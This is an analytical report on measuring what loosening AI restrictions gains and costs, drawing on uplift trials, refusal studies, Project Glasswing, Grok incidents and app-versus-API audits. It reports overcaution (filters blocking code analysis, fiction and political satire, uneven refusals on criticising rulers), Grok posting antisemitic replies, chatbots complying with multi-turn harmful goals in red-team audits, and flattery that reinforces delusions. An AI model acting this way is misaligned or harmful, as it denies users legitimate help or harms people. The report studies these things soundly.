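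Testing three groups would take about 1,050 people, nearly seven times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited for their trial. In an essay published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, one of that trial's authors puts its cost at $1.9 million and says that finding capable staff was a bigger obstacle than money. Measuring who reaches an intermediate step would take fewer people.

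### Motivation, time and skill

Trial participants differ from the people a restriction is meant to stop, in ways that can bias the result in either direction. In the laboratory trial, participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Many people who idly ask a chatbot about something dangerous would give up much sooner. But a determined attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks, and could also study at home, which the trial's rules prohibited.

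The conspiracy studies chose people who were unsure about a theory and then had a chatbot argue about it. Outside a study, someone first has to deploy a misleading chatbot or a user has to ask for one. The experiments measure the effect of a conversation, but can't show how many more such conversations would happen if restrictions were loosened. People who have these conversations outside a study may also react differently from the participants. Participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade.

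These studies also provide little evidence about how long the effects last. For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims. Belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level in the first study and 3.2 points below in the second. This is good evidence that an immediate correction works, but because all of these participants received one, nobody can tell how convinced they would have been a month later without it.

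Users' skill with models affects a trial's results because the trial measures a model and its users together, as METR points out. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. Heavier use didn't predict success at cell culture, so spending more time with a model may not be enough. On many of the computer-based tests, models working alone did better than novices using them. On one, the best model scored 61% by itself, while novices with models averaged 42%. The benefit could grow without new models if people become better at using them.

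Neither trial included experts trying to do something new. METR argues that trials with such experts are essential but will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

### Models released since mid-2025

METR notes that companies released four frontier models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and models have improved greatly since. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written requests better.

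The improvement extends to models that anyone can download and modify to remove refusals. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam and 12 other open-weight models scored between 48% and 61% on a test of practical knowledge about working with dangerous pathogens. On an earlier version of the test, the novices in Zhang's study scored 41% with mid-2025 models and 10% without them.

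Refusals barely affect scores on tests like these. On another biology test in the same report, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, the second-highest rate among the 13 models. Its accuracy was 37.9% overall and 39.8% excluding refusals. These tests can track how much models know, but measuring how much refusals withhold requires openly harmful requests, like the attack-planning questions in OpenAI's study.

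The laboratory trial is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help, and a repeat would probably find a larger benefit. We can't estimate how much larger from higher test scores, because mid-2025 models also did well on biology tests but made little difference to the core tasks.

### From completing a task to causing harm

The fourth conspiracy study measured one step between a changed belief and harm to others. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude, Gemini and Grok had raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Arguments against a theory reduced that share by an average of 24 points across the models.

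People seem to be more careful about what they publish than about what they privately find plausible. In the formula for added harm, this lowers the fraction of outputs that spread. Beliefs can still do harm without being posted, for example when someone refuses a vaccine. The participants also only reported what they would share and didn't publish anything.

The gap between an experiment and a real attack is wider in biology. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks that participants never had to combine. Someone planning an attack would have to get the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks themselves. They would also need the intention to kill people, which no trial can assign at random.

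Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that models made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The likelihood of an outbreak should rise much less than task success if other obstacles remain. The estimate is only a judgment, though, and forecasting has been difficult in this field. Experts and forecasters surveyed about the original trial had expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks, and 5% did.

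## Measuring what users gain from fewer refusals

Most experiments with less restricted models have tested whether people can do things that companies want to prevent. Loosening may also help people with legitimate work, and researchers can measure that help in much the same way as harm:

**added benefit = legitimate requests newly answered × share that lead to a finished task × value of each finished task × share not obtainable elsewhere**

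Answering more requests doesn't necessarily benefit users. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and it answers because its restrictions have been loosened, where before it would have refused. The answer may be wrong, in which case a refusal would have been better. Or the pharmacist may have a reference book within reach, so the answer saves two minutes at most.

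A study could measure each part of the formula in turn:

1. People who do the work write the list of requests, and researchers send it to the model before and after the change.
2. Participants carry out whole tasks, because one refusal can stop a long task halfway or make no difference to it.
3. Experts grade the finished work without knowing which version of the model helped with it.
4. Participants with the restricted version can use any other tool they like, and researchers record how long they take.

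Refusals may also discourage people from making some requests, an effect that compliance rates don't measure. An experiment could randomly give some participants a needless refusal early in a session. Researchers would then count how many rephrase the request, switch tools or give up, and how many still ask about related subjects later. But users who come to trust the model less may be better off if its advice is poor.

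### Health and drug-safety questions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a filter detects such a question, the system passes it to a less capable model from the company's Opus line, a step Anthropic calls a fallback.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that outside testers had to decide how to score these fallbacks. Artificial Analysis saw them on about 8% of the tasks in its general test, mostly science questions, and counted the weaker model's answers toward Fable's score. Vals AI published one score that included those answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Scores that include the weaker model's answers are closer to what users experienced, because users did get an answer.

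Before Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, users had reported that harmless requests triggered them and that some sessions stopped mid-task (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained the filter in August and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now reach Fable far more often.

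The 85% doesn't show how much better off these users are. Most of them had presumably been getting an answer from Opus 5, so they gained only as much as Fable's answer improved on it. On some work, that may be nothing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores on a test of scientific research tasks of 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the margin of error for the difference is:

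**2 × √(4² + 4²) ≈ 11 points**

The two models were therefore indistinguishable on that test. Medical questions might give a different result.

Drug safety is a harder case than general health. Anthropic still treats toxicology and molecular design as *dual-use*, meaning useful for both medicine and weapons, and sends such requests to Opus. A question about a medicine's side effects is ordinary health information, but a detailed question about how a compound poisons the body may count as dual-use.

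The August change would make a good natural experiment, because the restriction changed while the model stayed the same. Doctors could grade both models' answers to a sample of questions that the old filter blocked and the new one allows. If Fable's answers were better, researchers could then survey people about whether those answers changed their decisions.

### Flaws found by defenders

Security researchers also complained about Fable 5. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the model's filters often blocked legitimate requests, including simple ones like analysing code. Such complaints show what kinds of work the filters interrupted, but not how often. Security teams could measure the effect from their own records by counting the requests blocked in a month, the hours spent working around those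 blocks, and any flaws that went unfixed for longer as a result.

There is more evidence on what defenders can do with a powerful model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so they could search their own software for flaws. A month into the program, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

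HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla patched 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after using the model, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan of Firefox 148 had found with an earlier Claude model. This is some of the best evidence of benefit because Mozilla fixed the flaws as well as finding them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. On tests that mostly measured exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

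The public record suggests a large gain, but part of it may come from extra searching. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations were searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. One startup says some small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

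The results were also much weaker on curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, but only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work are probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. Those advantages could still save defenders a lot of time.

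Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. There are good reasons to keep unpatched flaws secret, but doing so also prevents outsiders from checking the count. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's ledger, across 113 software projects. The ledger listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate than as fixed.

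VulnCheck therefore questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were real. The two figures may not conflict, since a duplicate can be a real flaw. But finding a flaw that someone else had already reported added little or no benefit.

Project Glasswing also can't show what removing refusals achieves, because it compares a new model with older ones and spending rose over the same period. Isolating the effect of the restrictions requires comparing the same model with and without them.

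### Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic now has such a pair. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted organizations. If both versions attempt the same tasks, any difference in results beyond chance should come from the safeguards.

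Anthropic has published few paired results. This table combines figures for version 5.1 with those in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*:

| Test | Version | Mythos | Fable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 points |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 5.2 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 points |
| Simulated cyberattacks (CyScenarioBench) | 5.2 | 76.3% | Not given | Unknown |
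| Finding known flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | 5.2 | 89.6% | Not given | Unknown |
| Designing proteins | 5.2 | 85.1% | Not given | Unknown |

The safeguards seem to lower scores very little on the research test. If the margin of error is still about 11 points, the 0.7-point gap could easily be chance, but the test could also miss a real loss of several points. The coding gap is larger, but Anthropic gives no margin of error for it. When the safeguards stopped Fable 5.1 on that test, an Opus model completed the task, so the gap measures the difference between Mythos and a fallback model rather than a refusal.

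Fable has no score on the three tests where the safeguards should matter most. Opus 5.5's score of 67.6% on the simulated attacks, with its own safeguards off, is a rough guide. If Fable handed all of those tasks to Opus, and Opus attempted every one, Mythos would lead by 8.7 points. The lead would probably be larger with Opus's safeguards on, and smaller if Fable handled some of the tasks itself.

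Better test scores still wouldn't show that people get more done. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to Fable or Mythos and compare their finished work. The laboratory trial of novices lacked this comparison. Anthropic already has both versions needed to make it.

### Why vetted users can't stand in for the public

Even a good trial with Mythos's current users would not show what would happen if everyone had the model. Organizations apply because they expect to benefit, so their average gain is probably larger than the public's. They also have the skills to check its output. Glasswing partners were mostly searching software they maintained, so whoever found a flaw could usually get it fixed. Someone who finds a flaw in other people's software has to persuade busy maintainers to look at it.

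The risks also differ. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, each of which had to meet its entry requirements, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. If no vetted organization ever used Mythos for an attack, that would be good evidence about the vetting, but we would learn little about how many anonymous users would try.

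Anthropic could still learn more from the vetting programs. If more organizations qualify than it can admit at once, it could choose the first group by lottery and compare how quickly the admitted and waiting organizations fix flaws over the next few months. That would measure the benefit to qualified applicants. To learn about other users, it could relax one low-risk restriction for a random sample of ordinary accounts.

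### Fiction and art

Researchers at the University of Chicago studied the written policies of 14 popular AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about how the tools moderate content. Users generally said the tools blocked obviously malicious material effectively. But fiction writers complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists about blocks on ambiguous words. Identical requests sometimes got different results, and the explanations for blocks were often too generic to help.

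One Reddit user described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it". A count of refusals misses this kind of harm. The posts can't show how common it is, because people rarely post to say that a filter didn't interfere with their writing. They also can't show whether the writers gave up on their stories, finished them unaided or switched to another tool.

Some users do seem to switch models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. This is one anecdote, and it applies mostly to software developers. A writer may be able to switch in a few minutes, or may have to settle for a model that writes worse prose.

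Researchers could ask writers to finish a war story or a crime novel chapter with either a restricted or a loosened version of the same model. They would record how many writers finished and how long they took, and readers would rate the results without knowing which version each writer had used. The writers should also say whether the finished text was what they had wanted to write, because a model that steers every battle scene toward a peaceful ending could produce a well-rated story that the writer dislikes.

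### Criticizing governments

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, published its study of political criticism in July 2026. It tested ten models from six companies on five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). For each place, it chose four targets, such as the head of government or the ruling party. It made seven requests about each target, five times each, and collected 13,524 usable responses.

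Two of the seven requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The refusal rates given earlier, 14% for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones, cover these two requests. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was wider, at 16% and 59%. It wrote all five flyers criticizing Donald Trump and all five criticizing King Charles, but none criticizing Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. In some refusals it cited a rule against targeting any political leader, but it did not apply that rule to Trump.

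The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, so the law where the user was doesn't fully explain the refusals. Local law also makes the results for Taiwan hard to explain, because Taiwan has robust protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The Board says it can't determine the cause.

These refusal rates are higher than one might expect from Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' finding that outright refusals had become rare. The Board's requests were more pointed, because many named a ruler and mentioned a protest. The Board also counted evasive answers, such as a satirical poem with no criticism in it, as refusals.

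If models treated requests for material criticizing restrictive governments like those about permissive ones, they would answer about 200 more of every 1,000. The benefit to users is harder to estimate. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, so someone who knows about it can use it to write a critical flyer. But many people use apps built on a model they didn't choose, and may not realize that another would have answered. People living under restrictive governments may have the most use for the material and also run the greatest risk by distributing it. The flyer may also have no effect. Change.org's AI tool produced more persuasive petitions, but they won no more support.

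### Putting benefit and harm on one scale

To decide whether a loosening was worthwhile, somebody has to compare its benefits with its harms. One way is to give each outcome a price. Here is an example with 1,000 newly answered requests and invented figures throughout:

| Outcome | Requests | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User finishes a legitimate task that would otherwise have failed | 240 | +$50 | +$12,000 |
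| User follows a wrong answer instead of finding a better one | 30 | −$100 | −$3,000 |
| Criminal succeeds who would otherwise have failed | 2 | −$2,000 | −$4,000 |
| No difference to anyone | 728 | $0 | $0 |
| **All requests** | **1,000** | | **+$5,000** |

The loosening has a net gain of $5,000, but the result depends heavily on the cost assigned to the two crimes. Without them, the gain would be $9,000, so the loosening breaks even when each crime costs $4,500. If one of them cost $20,000 instead of $2,000, the total would be a loss of $13,000. The break-even point is more useful to publish than a single total, because readers can compare it with their own estimate of the harm.

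Rare disasters make the comparison much harder. Suppose the same loosening also carries a tiny risk of a $10 billion catastrophe. The chance that would cancel out the $5,000 gain is:

**5,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1 in 2 million for every 1,000 requests**

To rule out a risk of one catastrophe per two billion requests with 95% confidence, researchers would have to observe about six billion such requests without a catastrophe. A company deciding about biology restrictions therefore has to use judgment to estimate this risk, even though it matters most to the decision. Benefits can be just as uneven, since one request that uncovers a serious browser flaw could be worth more than all the others combined.

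The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Making fake bikini pictures benefits the user who enjoys it but harms the woman in the photo, and many people would find that unacceptable however many users enjoyed it. Some benefits also have no obvious monetary value, such as a protest flyer or the feeling of being understood that companion users describe. It makes sense to report results separately for users, victims and everyone else, whether or not they are then added up.

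### Looser restrictions or better-aimed ones

Critics of loosening can reply that users could have most of these benefits without the added harm if companies aimed their restrictions better. Anthropic's retraining of the biology filter is a good example of what they have in mind. But a filter can produce fewer false alarms either because it has become better at telling requests apart or because it triggers less often on everything. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 biology requests are dangerous (all figures invented):

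| | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 2,000 | 20 of 20 |
| Same filter, set to trigger less often | 300 | 12 of 20 |
| Retrained filter | 300 | 19 of 20 |

Both changes cut false alarms by 85%, but the first lets through eight dangerous requests and the second only one. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests. Its announcement doesn't give the share of these requests that the filter misses, which would show how well targeted the new restriction is.

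Anthropic made Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards more accurate and loosened the rules at the same time. It says the safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because everyone may now use the model to search for software flaws. That change loosens a restriction, since attackers search for flaws too. Fable still passes requests to write exploits to an Opus model.

More precise restrictions also help less when harmless and dangerous requests look the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and a skilled attacker can describe a weapons project as vaccine research. In the documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that its cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless requests as a safety margin. Vetting programs avoid part of this problem by assessing users instead of requests, but they exclude people who can't prove their credentials.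 At launch, only some American organizations could use Mythos 5.1.

The case for targeting restrictions more precisely is strongest for political criticism and fiction, where many of the refused requests were not dangerous. The Chicago researchers recommend warnings instead of blocks where possible. For example, a model could warn a protester about a flyer's risks under local law and still write it. Developers of open-weight models have fewer options because users can remove even precisely targeted restrictions.

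## Separating the model's effect from the platform's and the users'

A company that loosens a model often changes other things too. When X introduced Grok's photo editing, users got a permissive model, a quick way to send it requests and an audience for the results. Counting the images users made can't show which of these mattered most, or how much depended on the users themselves.

### Two changes at once

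Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 restricted requests a month and fulfils 20% of them, producing 200 outputs. The company then relaxes its rules, so the chatbot fulfils 80%, and adds a public one-click button, which raises requests to 10,000 a month.

| | Strict rules (20% fulfilled) | Looser rules (80% fulfilled) |
|---|---|---|
| No button (1,000 requests) | 200 outputs | 800 outputs |
| Public button (10,000 requests) | 2,000 outputs | 8,000 outputs |

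The two changes together add 7,800 outputs. The looser rules alone would have added 600, and the button alone 1,800. The remaining 5,400 appear only when the company makes both changes:

**combination = both − rules alone − button alone + neither = 8,000 − 800 − 2,000 + 200 = 5,400**

The model's share of the 7,800 depends on which change came first. Relaxing the rules would have added 600 outputs (8% of the total) if the company had done it before adding the button, and 6,000 (77%) if it had done it afterwards. Averaging the two orders gives 3,300 for the rules and 4,500 for the button, which add up to 7,800, but this split is only a bookkeeping convention.

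The rules make outputs four times as common and the button makes them ten times as common. Multiplying these effects accounts for the full 40-fold increase when the two are combined. But the number of people harmed depends on the number of outputs, so a study should report that number as well as the multiples.

Someone can decide which change to undo without dividing responsibility for the outputs between the changes. Restoring the strict rules would prevent 6,000 outputs, and removing the button would prevent 7,200. These add up to more than 7,800 because either step would prevent the 5,400 that depend on both.

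The table gives little information about the users. The 9,000 extra requests could come from existing users who ask more often, from people who had never made such requests, or from people who used to make them with another tool. Adding users as a third cause turns the table's four cells into eight, and a before-and-after study provides data for only two of them. Researchers have to estimate the other six from comparisons in which the platform, the model or the users stayed the same.

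### Same platform, new instructions: Grok in July 2025

In early July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line that day.

Four days later, the company instead blamed a code update, which it said had brought back old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. xAI said the update was live for about 16 hours and the underlying language model stayed the same. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please users, and some users had indeed been baiting it.

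This comes close to changing the instructions while holding the platform and the model fixed. But xAI changed the instructions twice within days, and users' requests changed too, because more people tried to provoke Grok once screenshots of its replies had spread. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, so replies from later that week make a poor baseline. The best comparison would be between replies from the first hours of the code update, before they became news, and replies from the same hours on earlier days.

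In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) published a dataset that could support such a comparison. GrokSet contains 182,707 timestamped conversations involving Grok on X, from March to early October 2025. But the sample is thin for July, the month that matters here. The researchers collected only about 150 conversations in each six-hour period that month, compared with up to 300 in most other months. Sixteen hours in July would therefore yield about 400 conversations, with roughly 890 replies from Grok.

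A program that detects abusive language flagged 366 of Grok's replies across the whole dataset, or 0.09%. At that rate, the 16 hours would contain:

**890 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.8 flagged replies**

A doubling of the rate would be impossible to detect in this sample. The rate would have to rise about fivefold for there to be a good chance of detecting the increase.

The program also flagged no identity attacks, meaning abuse aimed at groups such as religions, in the seven months, even though they include July 8. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. The program may also miss a hateful claim that contains no abusive words. Anyone judging the July change by these counts could wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

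GrokSet is more useful for studying the users' effect. Three annotators read all 366 flagged replies and found that Grok was rarely abusive without prompting. Typically, a user had asked it to play a character, or had been swearing at it and got the same tone back. Users had this effect under Grok's ordinary instructions. An instruction to match the tone of each post would probably multiply it, much as the button multiplies the effect of looser rules.

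Researchers could test this by sending friendly and hostile posts from GrokSet to the same model twice, once with the old instructions and once with the new ones. If the model gave hateful replies mainly to hostile posts under the new instructions, neither the users nor the instructions alone would explain the replies.

Detecting a change in instructions is easier than explaining its effects. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) asked models the same general questions under two system prompts. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how similar the two sets were on average. They then repeatedly shuffled answers between the sets to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

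In a test on Grok 4 with a real system prompt, the method correctly classified all 50 pairs of prompts, 37 different and 13 identical. It can't show whether a change did any harm. At the threshold used, it also raises a false alarm in about 5% of checks where nothing has changed, so hourly checks would produce about one false alarm a day.

### Same model, different products

Tests like these usually access a model through an API, which lets developers connect their own software to it. Most people use an app instead, where the company may add hidden instructions and filters. Comparing the two should show how much the app changes the model's behavior.

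In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) made this comparison for three chatbots and tested a fourth, Meta AI, only in its app. An AI model played a determined user who began with harmless questions and worked toward one of ten harmful goals, such as bullying a child, over up to 20 turns. The researchers ran 60 conversations for each product and counted those in which the chatbot fully complied.

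| Chatbot | Developer access | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

Using the same simulated user throughout largely removes the user effect. ChatGPT's 24-point gap is larger than the margin of error of about 18 points. It could come from the app's safeguards, from the models or from both, because the app and developer access used different models. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through developer access, while the app mostly gave them the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and occasionally the more powerful GPT-5.5.

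Claude comes closest to a fair comparison, because both tests used Haiku 4.5. The model almost always refused, so the app had little left to prevent, and the 5-point difference could be due to chance. Gemini's app also served a mixture of two models, and its 5-point difference is equally uninformative.

Meta AI's low figure, by contrast, came from its app blocking 87% of the conversations outright, mostly in response to the harmless opening questions. This prevented harmful answers, but partly through over-refusal, so a test that counted only harmful answers would make the app look better than it is.

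Averages can also hide changes in the model. Google released a new version of Gemini during the study, so Steel and colleagues repeated the developer-access test. Overall compliance rose only from 58% to 62%, but compliance with the self-harm goals fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4 of 12, while compliance with the bullying goal rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The samples are small, but the results suggest that one update can loosen one kind of restriction and tighten another.

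A model isn't reliably safer in an app than through developer access. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used another AI model to play someone with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through developer access as it did in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app.

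According to OpenAI's documentation, the developer versions existed to let people evaluate the models in the app, so comparing them with the app should have been a closer match than the ChatGPT comparison in the Canadian audit. But when Kirgis and colleagues tested one of the developer versions again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Researchers could easily mistake an unannounced update of that kind for an effect of the app.

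Updates can't explain every difference between a chatbot app and the developer version of the same model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to both within seconds of each other. Across seven systems and nine tests, the developer versions scored 3.4 points higher on average. The largest gap was on a test of flattery, in which a model reads two versions of a personal dispute with the blame reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the storyteller both times 28 percentage points more often in the app than in the developer version.

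Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts. For the five models with such prompts, the average size of the gap, in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The companies may also have been running different versions of the model in each place, which outsiders can't check.

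A company could separate the model's effect from that of the product around it by running one fixed version of the model and switching off the app's instructions, filters and other layers one at a time. This would not separate the model's effect from a platform effect such as public sharing. All of these tests took place in private chats, where nobody else could see or repost the answers.

### Same people, before and after a ban

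Following the same people through a change also helps separate its effects from differences in who uses the service, since a newly permissive service may attract users who already behaved differently. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) does this for online communities, using data on 25 moderation decisions from 2015 to 2023, mostly on Reddit. The data cover 339,125 users, with up to three months of posts before and after each decision.

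When a platform bans a community, the data include what members posted there before the ban and what they posted elsewhere before and after it. One example is Reddit's June 2020 ban of r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing political forum.

| Posts by the forum's regular members | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| In r/ChapoTrapHouse | 865,937 | None, as it no longer existed |
| Elsewhere | 1,272,364 | 1,279,975 |
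| Total | 2,138,301 | 1,279,975 |

If these people had moved all their activity to the other communities in the data, their posts there would have risen by 68%. Instead, those posts rose by 0.6%, and their total posts fell by 40%. This suggests that much of the activity depended on that particular forum.

The figures come from Cerulli and colleagues, but the inference rests only on a before-and-after comparison. Some members may have opened new accounts or moved to sites outside the data, and post counts don't measure changes in tone. Members might also have posted less that summer even without the ban. Comparing them with members of a similar forum that Reddit did not ban would help with that last problem.

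The same approach would work for a chatbot. A company could follow its existing users through a loosening, record whether they made more restricted requests, and survey them about what they did with other tools. If the same people made ten times as many requests after a button appeared, a change in who was using the chatbot couldn't explain the increase.

But following existing users leaves out everyone the change attracts. Suppose newcomers made all 9,000 of the extra requests in the invented example. The existing users would still make 1,000 requests, of which the chatbot would now fulfil 800 instead of 200. A study of those users would count only 600 of the 7,800 added outputs, and researchers could easily mistake that for the whole effect. The study by Cerulli and colleagues has a similar limit, because it includes only people who had posted at least ten times in a community during the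 three months before the decision.

### Four steps merged into one

Fontana and colleagues argue that Grok on X differed from earlier tools in a way that image counts alone don't capture. Someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person used to need four steps:

1. Find a tool that could make it, such as a "nudifying" app.
2. Obtain a photo of the person and upload it.
3. Make the image in private.
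4. Publish it somewhere else.

Each step took effort and gave the person a chance to stop. On X, the tool was part of the platform, the photo was often already in the thread, and Grok posted the result as a public reply. A single message could therefore replace all four steps.

Small obstacles can add up to a large effect. Suppose 1,000 people have a passing urge to make such an image, and half of those remaining give up at each of the four steps. Only about 63 would publish one. If a platform removes all four obstacles, as many as 1,000 might, even though the new model is no more permissive than the old tool. Merging the last two steps also means that a request publishes the image, even for people who would have made one but kept it to themselves.

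The argument also helps explain why the model's restrictions are hard to separate from the platform. In the confirmed cases, users often asked for changes that can be harmless in another setting. About 54% involved a sexualized outfit, 20% a new pose or camera angle, and 15% a different material or more transparent clothing. Most cases combined several of these changes. A request to put someone in a bunny suit might be fine for a cartoon character or the user's own photo. On X, the photo was often of a stranger, so a model that screened only the wording of the request would miss what made it abusive.

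This is a plausible account of how the platform added to the harm, but Fontana and colleagues didn't test it. They studied only Grok on X, after the feature had launched, so they have no comparison group that used the same model but had to publish the images themselves. Image-making fell after X began charging for the feature, which fits this account because payment restored one obstacle, but the fall has other possible explanations.

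Making everything public could also exaggerate the increase. People who used private apps before Grok left no public record, so if they switched to X, the number of visible images would rise even if the total stayed the same. Some people may also hesitate to make an abusive request publicly under their own account name, which would partly offset the convenience.

### Whether people go elsewhere

Removing obstacles adds less harm if the same people would have got what they wanted from another source. In the invented example, suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 requests come from people who left another tool, and that tool would have fulfilled 80% of those requests. Then 1,600 of the 8,000 outputs would have existed anyway. The company's own count rises by 7,800, but the total across all tools rises by only 6,200.

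In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for substitution after restrictions tightened. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual videos, shut down after a service provider withdrew its service.

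The researchers tracked three other forums for 48 weeks, leaving two unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. For each section that carried fake or AI-made sexual images, they built a synthetic control from the same site's sections for other pornography. They then repeated the analysis on those other sections, as if the events had affected them too, and ranked all the sections by how sharply each departed from its own control, with 1 being the sharpest.

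| Section and measure | Average weekly difference from the control | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts on a request board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Website A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
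| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |

The law's passage and the shutdown clearly did not suppress activity on these forums. Only the "Celebrities" section declined relative to its control, and that could be due to chance or to users choosing different tags. The 4chan result is weaker than its size suggests, because a rank of 1 out of 10 would occur by chance one time in ten. An outage also took 4chan offline for 11 days shortly before the House vote, so its recovery is hard to separate from any effect of the law.

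Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity from one place to another. Their own figures suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. They cite an earlier count of 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes. Spread over the seven years the site existed, that is about 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week. It also gained about 2,550 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks after the vote, more than MrDeepfakes had in that count. (Someone who returned after two months of silence would count again, and people who only watched videos on MrDeepfakes may have begun posting elsewhere.)

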